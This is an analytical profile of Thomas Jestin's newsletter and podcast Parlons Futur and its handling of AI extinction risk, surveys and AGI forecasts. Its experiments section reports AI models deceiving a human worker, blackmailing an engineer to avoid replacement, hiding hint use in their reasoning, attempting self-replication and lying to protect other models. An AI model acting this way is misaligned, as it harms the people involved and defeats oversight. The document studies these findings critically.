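# Thomas Jestin's Parlons Futur and its coverage of AI risk

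## Who Thomas Jestin is and what Parlons Futur publishes

Thomas Jestin is a French entrepreneur who writes and hosts Parlons Futur ("Let's talk about the future"), a newsletter and podcast on technology, science, economics, geopolitics, defence and space. The newsletter covers AI more than any other subject. Jestin has a recurring interest in the possibility that AI could threaten human survival, but it's a small part of what he publishes. He runs businesses, one of which sells AI, and is neither an AI researcher nor a full-time campaigner. On the side, he reads a lot of news and shares what strikes him.

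### Career and business interests

Jestin studied management and entrepreneurship at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School from 2003 to 2006 and started the digital agency KRDS in 2008, according to The Org's career profile *Thomas Jestin*. *Social media agency & voice applications*, a page from the start-up incubator IMT Starter, lists Antoine Sandrin and Thomas Guenoux as co-founders and describes KRDS as the first agency to support European brands on Facebook. The agency's marketing work covered social media strategy, applications for social networks and ad buying.

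By April 2023, KRDS had offices in six countries across France and Asia, and Jestin ran it from Singapore. He gave these details in a short biographical note at the end of the newsletter issue *Mouse has 2 biological dads; GPT4 saved this dog*, where he also said he had written more than 50 articles, many of them published in Journal du Net, Les Échos, L'Express and the Huffington Post.

That note leaves out YeldaAI, the other company Jestin co-founded with Guenoux. YeldaAI, which says it launched in 2018, sells AI that answers telephones for businesses and public bodies. It raised $275,000 in early funding and another $550,000 in 2020, and added generative AI to its product in 2023. One customer, the energy supplier Ohm Energie, now uses it for 500,000 calls a year, by YeldaAI's count. Jestin introduces himself as YeldaAI's co-founder in the opening lines of the late May 2025 newsletter,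 *AI existential risk; robot mille-pattes; moto volante; robot devient fou*, so regular readers at the time could know he had a business interest in AI.

Jestin has a financial stake in AI, though it isn't obvious which way this influences him. A company that sells telephone agents to town halls wants its customers to trust AI, and talk of extinction hardly helps. But anyone who sells AI gains when people believe the technology is getting powerful fast, and Jestin gives a lot of space to impressive demonstrations.

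He also belongs to two think tanks, according to YeldaAI's *Our Team*. NXU, near Toulouse, brings together scientists, philosophers and business leaders to discuss nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Its topics include transhumanism and genome modification, according to the directory On Think Tanks. ESSEC's *Live Better & Longer with AI* (2018) describes the other, Live with AI, as 50 people from France and Singapore who all believe that AI will benefit society. In the foundation's own report, Live with AI (2019), co-founder Eleonore Ferreyrol-Alesi wrote that the danger of the Terminator story was that it distracted from AI's real risks and opportunities. Jestin was on Live with AI's board at some point, and he later devoted a podcast episode to the risk she had dismissed.

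### The newsletter

Parlons Futur existed as a newsletter by October 2019, when Jestin reused one of its items as the description of a podcast episode. The formula at the top of each issue has hardly changed since the early 2020s: at most once a week, a selection of news boiled down to bullet points, to help readers get a better grip on the future. The subjects have multiplied. In an issue from about 2021, *Pas de livre sans sous-vêtement, Musk impose le net aux Taliban*, Jestin offered only technology, science and economics. He had added geopolitics and defence by late 2022, in *Gigantic floating city design*, and space by December 2025, in *Tout brûler jusqu'à la Manche ?*

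Jestin structured the older issues like a meal. In April 2023, "L'apéro" ("pre-dinner drinks") had about seventeen short items, many of them just a headline, a link and a line or two of quotation. They included reports that Samsung employees had pasted trade secrets into ChatGPT and that an image generator built by eleven people was outdoing Adobe's. Longer summaries followed under "À table !" ("dinner's ready"). One sets out an argument about automation and jobs: machines make a product cheaper, demand soars, and firms hire people for the remaining tasks, but eventually buyers have all they want while productivity keeps rising, so employment in the trade falls. Another sorts the AI world into four camps over the pause letter, a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the closing section, "L'addition ?" ("the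 bill?"), Jestin charged nothing and asked readers to forward the email, star it in their inbox or click on the heart at the bottom.

Jestin writes Parlons Futur in French, but much of the content is in English, so someone who reads only French would miss a large part of any issue. He copies sentences from The Economist, the New York Times or Wired without translating them, though he sometimes adds a French gloss after an awkward word, such as "(mille-pattes)" after "centipede". By late 2023, in *World's largest aircraft; le SpaceX français ?*, his standard introduction promised sources in both languages.

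This way of working makes it hard to tell who is speaking, though Jestin sometimes marks his own comments. In April 2023 he summarised a radio interview in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that AI would create new jobs as it destroyed old ones, and gave YouTubers and influencers as examples. Under the label "Mon commentaire", Jestin doubted that displaced office workers could all become influencers. He argued that most people who lose jobs to a technology firm end up in less productive sectors, or in hard and badly paid work such as deliveries and warehouses. In December 2025 he ran a "quick check" on a solar-powered motorcycle. Assuming one square metre of panels at a generous 200 watts and a battery of 10,000 watt-hours, he calculated that a full charge would take five days in the sun, at ten hours a day. In an issue from early 2026 he suggested that job applicants send a personal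 video, now that AI writes everybody's cover letter, and signed the suggestion "(Thomas)".

Elsewhere it is harder to tell Jestin's words from those of his sources. The same issue from early 2026 contains a chatty account of LeCun's quarrel with Meta, with the phrase "don't get me wrong", and only the words "nice analysis" beside the link suggest that someone else wrote it. In December 2025 the newsletter ran an unsigned passage that dismissed a US Census Bureau survey of AI use as having "zero value", and a reader can't tell whether Jestin reached that verdict or copied it. He includes items he finds worth reading, so including one doesn't show that he agrees with it.

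Sometime between late 2023 and May 2025, Jestin split the newsletter in two. Free subscribers get the short items and occasionally one longer summary. Paying subscribers get the rest of the long summaries the following week, along with the archives, for about the price of a coffee a week, which he describes as the minimum Substack allows. The free edition ends with a list of the paywalled pieces, which include some of the weightier AI material. In early 2026 the list included summaries of a 30-page essay on the risks of powerful AI, written by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and of the new "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Jestin added "Sont perchés ?" (roughly "Are they off their heads?") beside the constitution summary.

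### How much of an issue concerns AI, and how much concerns danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of human control over the future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ and some researchers reject the notion. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Most arguments that AI could be an existential risk are based on the fear that someone will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

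The free edition of late May 2025 has 36 items. About 24 of them, two thirds, concern AI, if one includes self-driving taxis but leaves out robots and drones that appear mainly as machinery. Five of those 24 deal with the danger that AI might escape human control or understanding:

- a warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in a TED talk;
- a set of "quick reminders" on existential risk;
- Amodei's admission that nobody knows in detail why these systems make the choices they do;
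- research by Anthropic finding that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't reliably match how it reached its answer;
- a test in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.

Items about danger in this sense make up about a fifth of the AI items and a seventh of all items. A looser definition would include a few more, such as the item on software that helps police get around bans on facial recognition.

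That issue's figure is probably at the high end, since Jestin put existential risk first in its title. A later issue, *First synthetic cell, IA déchiffre papyrus carbonisé et déniche footballeurs*, from about July 2026, has a lower one. About 19 of its 33 free items concern AI, and two or three of those concern danger, depending on whether one counts Chinese research into predicting which citizens might cause political trouble. The rest of the AI news is about prices, chips, investment, medicine and a feature film that fifteen people generated in two weeks. The issue also covers bacteria in fog droplets and a 92-year-old sprinter. This count excludes that week's paywalled summary of Anthropic's call for a global pause in AI development.

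### The podcast

The oldest episode in the Parlons Futur podcast archive, published on 12 November 2018, is an interview with Jacques Attali, the French economist and essayist who once advised President François Mitterrand. The interview covered AI from the first minutes. According to the show notes, which list the questions with their times, Jestin began by asking what artificial intelligence and human intelligence are. He then asked whether one should separate intelligence from consciousness, and whether one can imagine intelligent machines that aren't conscious. The notes don't include Attali's answer, but they do quote his low opinion of AI in general, which he described as a crude and useful prediction technique and a passing stage before far more promising sciences.

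Most of the remaining questions are political and economic, such as whether AI would increase the power of the American technology giants, serve totalitarian states, or cause mass unemployment. Jestin built a forecast into one of them, asking whether jobs that rest on human contact were really safe, given that AI would soon understand human emotions and simulate them perfectly. The last question was whether Attali believed in the Singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves will set off progress too fast for people to follow or predict. Attali dismissed its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, as "un gentil naïf" (a nice naive man) with an infinite lack of culture. None of the listed questions is about whether AI might wipe out humanity or escape its control.

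The show grew slowly, and its subjects varied. In 2019 Jestin published a long conversation with Nicolas Colin, co-founder of the start-up investment firm The Family, and explained how OpenAI had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In 2020 and early 2021 he summarised books on the rivalry between China and the United States. He returned to AI in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, with a run of solo episodes. In one he criticised a French television debate on AI in detail. In another he summarised the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who helped to found alignment research and expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone.

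The count had reached 61 by 2 July 2025, according to the listing in PodcastAI's *Thomas Jestin*. The last five episodes on that listing give a fair idea of the mix:

- an interview on Ukraine, Taiwan and AI in war (68 minutes);
- a solo talk on why human intelligence has declined for 10,000 years (48 minutes);
- a solo talk on AI as an existential risk (12 minutes);
- an interview with Robert Zubrin, the American engineer who campaigns for settling Mars (71 minutes);
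- a solo talk on humanoid robots (9 minutes).

An October 2024 episode was about superintelligence. Since the summer of 2025, Jestin has added solo episodes on LeCun's rejection of AGI, whether the AI bubble will burst, and whether we live in a simulation, plus an interview about Russia and the Atlantic with Stéphane Audrand, a consultant on international risks and naval reserve officer. The Audrand interview is still at the top of the list of recent episodes in *Wearable robotic tail; robot fait du ping-pong, du patin à glace*, from the spring of 2026.

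Jestin's interviews usually cover energy, natural resources, space, business or defence. Besides Attali, Colin, Zubrin and Audrand, the guests he has advertised include Philippe Bihouix, co-author of a comic book on the limits of natural resources; Pierre Bellanger, founder of the radio group Skyrock; and a defence expert. None of them is a specialist in AI safety. Jestin discusses existential risk only in solo talks, so his listeners hear the researchers' arguments in his retelling, with nobody from the field there to correct him or answer follow-up questions.

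AI also comes up in some of the other interviews. Parlons Futur's *Conversation with Casey Handmer* (2023), recorded in English, runs for more than two and a half hours. Handmer is a former NASA engineer whose company, Terraform Industries, aims to make natural gas from sunlight, air and water. One of the 41 entries in the timed outline concerns AI. Jestin asked how progress in AI affected the company's work, and what AGI would do.

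## Jestin's argument that AI could threaten human survival

Jestin's case for taking extinction seriously fits into about a dozen lines. He ran it in the late May 2025 newsletter under the heading "Some quick reminders on AI existential risk". On 12 June Jestin (2025), in *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"*, a podcast episode, used the same lines as show notes. As an argument, it goes like this:

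1. The three most cited AI researchers of all time, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, are vocally concerned, and one of them puts the risk of extinction above 50%.
2. The heads of four leading AI companies have acknowledged that the risk is real: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind).
3. Half of surveyed AI researchers see double-digit odds of extinction.
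4. So AI poses a non-negligible existential risk.

The conclusion comes from the episode's title, where Jestin quotes it and attributes it to the three researchers. The premises are all about what somebody believes, and none of them explains how an AI would come to kill anyone.

Relying on experts can be reasonable. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because doctors told them so. But doctors have data on smokers' deaths, and nobody has comparable data on human extinction caused by AI, so the strength of the argument depends largely on who the experts are and what they actually said.

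### The three researchers

Jestin doesn't name the researcher who puts the risk above 50%, but it is Hinton. In 2024 Hinton said this was his own estimate, but that he usually gave 10 to 20% to allow for colleagues who worry less. That December, he used the lower range on BBC radio for the chance of extinction within thirty years. The lower range also appears a few lines further down Jestin's list, where Musk agrees with Hinton on "about 10% or 20%", but Jestin doesn't explain the difference.

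Neither number was calculated. In March 2023, Jestin relayed in *Superhuman* a CBS interview in which Hinton said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would try to wipe out humanity. Hinton then thought the bigger problem was a few governments and companies monopolising the technology. He moved to better than even odds in little more than a year, which is a good reason to treat the 50% as a measure of how alarmed he is.

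In the TED talk that Jestin quoted just above his "reminders", Bengio said that AI may become smarter than people and have goals that don't match ours. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that training an AI is like raising a tiger cub, because nobody knows whether the adult will be friendly. But extinction is only part of what he fears. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) described two other catastrophic risks besides the loss of control to rogue AIs: weak actors using AI to cause chaos, and strong actors using it to concentrate power.

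Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is the least vocal of the three. In July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team to work on alignment, he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction. Jestin noted Sutskever's move to alignment work that December. A month earlier, in *Entretien exclusif ; humanity's first space battle*, Jestin had relayed a different idea of Sutskever's, that many people might choose to become "part AI".

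Choosing the most cited researchers is convenient for the argument because it leaves out Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear that AI threatens human survival is misplaced. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, so a list of the award's three winners would have included him.

### The four company heads

The four quotations come from different periods, but Jestin prints them without dates, which makes them look like a joint statement. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded. Amodei's remark that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity seems to come from a 2017 podcast interview, when he was a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist. Musk gave his estimate of 10 or 20%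 at a conference in March 2024, and added that the good outcome was more likely than the bad one.

The four also make different claims. Musk gives a probability, while Amodei says only that such an outcome is possible. Hassabis says that the probability is "definitely non-zero" and that work on the problem should have started already. But a non-zero risk can still be small enough to neglect, as most people do with the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth next year. Only Altman's and Musk's statements are strong enough to support Jestin's conclusion that the risk is *non-negligible*.

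Jestin could have cited better evidence. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever signed it too. Jestin's own archive also had a stronger quotation from Altman. In *See what an AI just beat human at for the first time* (March 2023), Jestin summarised a post in which Altman, by then running OpenAI, wrote that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential". Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly, which covers more than extinction. Storchan's *L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité* (2026) is a French translation, with commentary, of an essay Amodei wrote that June.

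### What the surveys measured

The claim about "half of surveyed AI researchers" goes back to at least April 2023 in the newsletter, when Jestin relayed that a 2022 survey had questioned over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or of some similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording is from a New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, and it's misleading. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, sent the survey to people who had published at either of two big machine-learning conferences, most of whom had no part in running a leading company. Only 162 of the 700 or so answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, because AI Impacts gave different questions to different random groups.

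Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 with a much larger sample and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% |
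| Share giving 10% or more | about half, on the wording about control | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording |

The two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about control is narrower and should have the lower median, but its median was twice as high in both surveys. Each group saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that most researchers don't have a settled number in mind and make one up when asked.

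Readers can also easily mistake "half say at least 10%" for "experts expect a 10% chance". If five of ten researchers answer 1% and the other five answer 10%, half give at least 10%, and the average is 5.5%. If the more worried five answer 50% instead, half still give at least 10%, but the average rises to 25.5%. In the real data, a minority with very high estimates pulls the average well above the median. People also tend to give round numbers like 10%, so the share who said *more* than 10% is smaller than the share who said at least 10%.

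By 2025 Jestin had shortened all this to "double-digit odds of extinction". This left out the disempowerment clause, though some respondents may have been thinking of a world where people survive but no longer decide anything. About five in six of the invited researchers never replied, and it's hard to know whether the worried were more or less likely to answer than the rest. Even so, a large share of the people who publish in the field, most of them not famous and with no company to promote, put the chance of something like extinction at one in ten or higher. That supports "non-negligible" better than anything else on Jestin's list.

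The same April 2023 issue also reported that 36% of researchers believed AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe", and attributed the figure to a survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford had only reported the figure, in its annual AI Index. It came from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 poll of 480 language-technology researchers by Julian Michael of New York University and colleagues. They asked respondents whether they agreed that decisions made by AI could *plausibly* cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could agree with that, and a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so the 36% doesn't measure the same thing as the other surveys.

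### Should anyone believe the worried experts?

Jestin's notes don't raise two objections to relying on alarmed experts. Company heads who call their own product potentially lethal are also telling investors how powerful it is, and anyone who looks for brilliant people who are alarmed will find some. Jestin had already published a harsher objection, though. In December 2023 he relayed the technology analyst Benedict Evans's view that nobody can know how close the machines are, because there is no accepted theory of intelligence. Evans wrote that Hinton is "worried because he doesn't know, not because he does", which weakens any appeal to Hinton's authority.

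The charge of self-interest is strongest against Musk and Altman, though it is a little weaker for Altman because he had no AI company to advertise in February 2015. It doesn't work against Bengio at all. He was already the most cited computer scientist in the world in 2022, according to Machines Like Us' *Yoshua Bengio Doesn't Think We're Ready for Superhuman AI* (2024), and began to fear extinction afterwards. He didn't build his reputation on warnings about AI, and by giving them he has to say that his life's work may have been dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

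Employees have since joined in, apparently against their own financial interest. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that some 1,337 people at the main Western laboratories, including senior staff, had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Millions of people learned that researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20%, figures Jestin's listeners had heard fifteen months earlier.

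Evans's point is harder to answer because it is true that nobody knows. But not knowing doesn't favour the optimists. If no theory can show whether a superintelligence would be safe, a confident estimate of zero is as unfounded as Hinton's 50%. Jestin concludes only that the risk is more than negligible, and the testimony is enough to support that. It can't establish whether the right figure is 2% or 60%, which would require an account of how things would go wrong.

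### The mechanism, from Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Jestin has relayed two such accounts, both in 2023. One was an essay linked in Altman's post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky assumes an AI about as capable as a person, not a superintelligence, and observes that training it takes enormous computing power, which its owner could then use to run copies. He estimates that this would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Such a population could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Jestin also relayed the essay's conclusions that AIs can be dangerous without bodies, that spreading them among many companies won't necessarily create a balance of power, and that there may be no clear warning beforehand. Karnofsky leaves to other essays the question of why the copies would try to defeat humanity.

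Eliezer Yudkowsky tries to explain why an AI would threaten human survival. In the title of his 2023 episode on Yudkowsky, Jestin asks whether a super AI would mean the end of humanity. In the April 2023 newsletter, he quoted the core argument of Yudkowsky's article in Time, that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In that article and in interviews from the same weeks, Yudkowsky reasons roughly as follows.

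- Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust a giant array of numbers until its outputs look right, and nobody can read the goals off the numbers.
- A system that learns to predict human text learns to imitate every kind of person. That makes it something like an actor, and an actor who plays a kind man needn't be one.
- Whatever drives it does end up with will be a distorted version of what training rewarded. As it gets smarter, it will pursue them more coherently.
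- For nearly any such drive, the best possible arrangement of the world has no humans in it. The AI needn't hate people to use the atoms they are made of.
- It won't stay inside computers. It could, for example, email DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order.
- Engineers normally learn from failure. Here the first serious failure kills the engineers, so they would have to get it right on the first try.

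He concludes from this that governments should shut down all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely. He doesn't claim that the models of 2023 were dangerous.

The argument depends on the claims about imitation and distorted drives. One reply is that a system trained on human writing might pick up something close to human motives. Yudkowsky's actor analogy is a good reason to think this isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't support his much stronger claim that the chance of it working out is practically zero, because many people do become what they spend years pretending to be. Most researchers seem to reject the argument around this point, since someone who accepted every step would be unlikely to put the risk at only 5 or 10% in a survey.

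It isn't clear whether Jestin accepts these steps. In the newsletter, he placed Yudkowsky among "les plus radicaux". His own argument two years later uses none of them.

### The experiments

Jestin has also reported on tests of real models, some of which are relevant to specific steps in the argument: whether an AI could survive on its own, whether it would act against people to preserve itself, and whether anyone would notice.

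*Superhuman* covered the earliest, from an Ars Technica report. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether this set-up, on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down, and found that it couldn't. GPT-4 did get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Jestin reported both the failure and the lie, which became famous. According to ARC's own account, though, a researcher operated the browser and prompted the model along the way.

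The negative result is now dated. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark that splits self-replication into smaller tasks, such as buying computing power or copying a model's files out of a secure system. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks with ten attempts at each task. The institute still judged that no model could complete the whole sequence, but stronger models have been released since.

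In the May 2025 issue, Jestin covered a blackmail test of AI self-preservation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was cheating on his wife. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. Jestin added that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail the last resort. This caveat is important, and many retellings left it out, but it doesn't invalidate the result. Anthropic reported that Claude attempted blackmail 84% of the time even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. A month later, the company ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers and found blackmail in most of them, at rates up to 96%. Explicitly instructing the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't stop it.

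Jestin returned to the blackmail story in an issue from about July 2026, citing an Ars Technica report that Anthropic now blamed the behavior mainly on training data, specifically internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. He did not comment on this explanation. If Claude was imitating a science fiction villain, the blackmail is weak evidence for the alien drives Yudkowsky describes, and better training data might prevent it. But an engineer would be blackmailed whether the AI meant it or was playing a part, and Anthropic identified the cause only after releasing the model.

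The third experiment concerned reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Jestin concluded that reading a model's reasoning is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without written reasoning. A complicated plot may therefore be harder to hide than the use of a quiz hint.

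By spring 2026, Jestin was advertising a paid summary of research in which AI models "Lie, Cheat, and Steal" to protect other models from deletion. None of these tests shows an AI that could threaten humanity, but they make some of the steps that sounded like science fiction in 2023 look like ordinary, unsolved engineering problems.

### "Sont perchés ?"

Jestin usually expresses his own doubts in asides, and his favourite word for them is "perché". When he summarised Altman's post on AGI in March 2023, he warned readers that it was "assez perché" (pretty far out) but deserved attention because the head of OpenAI had written it. He used the same reasoning in 2025, arguing that an idea that sounded mad should be taken seriously because of who was saying it.

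Jestin used the word "perchés" again in early 2026, when he wrote "Sont perchés ?" beside his summary of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model should think and behave. He picked two quotations "to give a taste". In one, Anthropic hopes to guide how Claude approaches questions about its nature and place in the world. In the other, the company says it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and wellbeing".

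Jestin was mocking the idea that a program might have an inner life. The teaser left out the constitution's instruction that Claude not undermine human oversight of AI, which has far more to do with survival. Later, in the summer of 2026, he published, without any aside, a statement by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that his team keeps finding states inside these models that function like joy, fear and grief.

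## What Parlons Futur says about AGI and the speed of AI progress

Jestin gives no dates in his argument about extinction. For an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, his listeners have to go back to a 19-minute solo episode from 10 October 2024. In the show notes, Parlons Futur (2024) quotes Sam Altman: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman added that it might take longer, but that he was confident of getting there. Jestin asks whether this is possible, how it would happen, and what the constraints and risks are, but the notes don't include his answers.

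### Altman's "few thousand days"

Altman published his essay on 23 September 2024. A thousand days after that is June 2027, two thousand is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032. "A few" normally means more than one, so the most natural reading is the early 2030s. His prediction would be hard to prove wrong, though, because he said only that superintelligence was possible by then and that it might take longer.

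Below the quotation, Jestin lists the five levels that OpenAI uses to rank its progress:

1. AI that can hold a conversation, which is where OpenAI thought it was.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Jestin's notes have "where we're entering" beside this one.
3. "Agents", which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. AI that can come up with new innovations.
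5. AI that can do the work of an organisation, "same as AGI or superintelligence".

AGI and superintelligence are different. An AI that did everything the staff of an ordinary insurance company do, about as well as they do, would reach level 5 and count as AGI, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence. AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, since its owner could run thousands of copies day and night, but forecasters disagree about how long that step would take. Altman's sentence was about superintelligence, so AGI should come sooner than his date, which a listener working from these notes could easily miss.

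The meaning of AGI also varies, even within a single issue. In late 2023, Jestin relayed a description of it as AI with abilities similar to or better than those of the human brain. In an issue from early March 2025, Altman calls AGI a "weakly defined term" and uses it to mean a system that tackles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. Demis Hassabis sets a much harder test in the same issue, inventing relativity with only the knowledge Einstein had, so an AI could meet Altman's definition years before it passed this test.

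Jestin also partly answered the "how" of October 2024 in that issue, by summarising an essay in which Altman made three observations about the economics of AI. The first is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Jestin explained in French that more data and computing power do increase intelligence, but with diminishing returns. If ten times the resources bring one step up, the next step requires a hundred times the original amount, and the one after that a thousand times.

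Altman's second observation is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. His third is that the economic value of each extra step is "super-exponential". If each step multiplied the value by only five while the cost rose tenfold, investors would eventually lose money. Super-exponential growth means that the multiplier keeps rising, so it must pass ten at some point, and from then on more spending pays off. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third observation, for which he had no measurements.

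### Other people's forecasts

Jestin has relayed many other forecasts, mostly without comment. Hinton's and Gates's come from *Superhuman*, in March 2023. The 2025 forecasts come from the early March, late March and late May issues, and from *The AI bubble* (about 20 November).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | General-purpose AI, perhaps in 20 years or less | By 2043 |
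| Bill Gates, 2023 | AGI "a decade away or a century away" | 2033 to 2123 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI matches a mid-level software engineer | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AI comes up with important scientific conjectures itself, in 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI runs 85% of a large division at OpenAI within a "small single digit number of years" | Around 2030 |

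Until recently, Hinton had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. Gates thought the breakthroughs of early 2023 had brought it no closer. In the same issue, Jestin called a Microsoft paper "extraordinary" for finding "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought the claim was silly and the paper was a press release.

Two items in *Superhuman* show people underestimating how fast AI would improve. In January 2023, the American economics professor Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably score an A on his midterm exams before 2029. GPT-4 scored an A within three months. A single A didn't prove reliability, so it didn't settle the bet by itself, but Caplan had bet that reliable As were at least six years away. Gates had made a similar mistake in mid-2022, when he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an advanced school biology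 exam, which he thought would take two or three years. By September, OpenAI's model was answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

Amodei erred in the other direction. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but he did not limit his forecast to them, and September 2025 was much too early for software as a whole. The difference may be that passing an exam requires only a capable model, while AI can write 90% of the world's code only if millions of programmers and their employers change how they work.

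### A century of progress in ten years

Early in 2025 Jestin released an episode called "100 ans de progrès compressés en 10 ans ?", about a debate stirring "la haute sphère de l'IA" (the upper reaches of AI). The title doesn't name the debaters, but the most likely candidates are Amodei and Thomas Wolf, the French co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei had written about a "compressed 21st century" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Wolf attacked the idea in early March. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* summed up Amodei's claim as 100 years of discoveries in five to ten years, which is close to Jestin's wording.

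Another possibility is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published the same month by Forethought, a British research group. Forethought estimates that the thinking done by AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. Even at half that pace, AI could contribute more to technology than all human researchers, then grow another millionfold within a decade and drive a century's worth of progress.

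Amodei's own prediction was narrower than the slogan, since it concerned biology and medicine and started only once powerful AI existed. In the central passage, quoted by Manton (2024) in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, he predicts that five to ten years would then bring the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100, roughly a tenfold speed-up. Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks scientists who were smarter and better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more. In his view, a data centre full of AIs smarter than Nobel Prize winners would make those discoveries.

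Wolf agrees that a few breakthroughs matter far more than everything else, but he doubts that today's methods will produce them. In *The Einstein AI model*, he explains that he was a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher, because he could answer any question a professor set but couldn't think of a good one himself. AI developers train and test their models on questions with known answers, so he expects them to get "a country of yes-men on servers". He told Fortune (2025) that once someone has asked the right question in science, the answer is often obvious.

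Wolf also responded to the most popular counterexample, "move 37", which helped AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing that move. In the early March issue, Jestin relayed the view of Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, that language models were on track to discover equally surprising ways of thinking. Wolf thought move 37 was still a top student's answer to a question set by the rules, and that a breakthrough would have been inventing Go itself.

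In *Will AI solve biology?*, the French neuroscientist Romain Brette raises an objection that would hold even if AI learned to ask good questions. AI's great successes have been in mathematics, games and programming, where rules define the whole problem. A biologist's model is a rough idealisation of something nobody fully understands, so learning anything new about life requires studying life. Scientists also can't tell in advance which leads are good. Brette's best example is neural networks, which most AI researchers gave up on in the 1990s because they had a reasonable argument that training would get stuck. Researchers only learned that this mattered little in very large networks after someone tried them.

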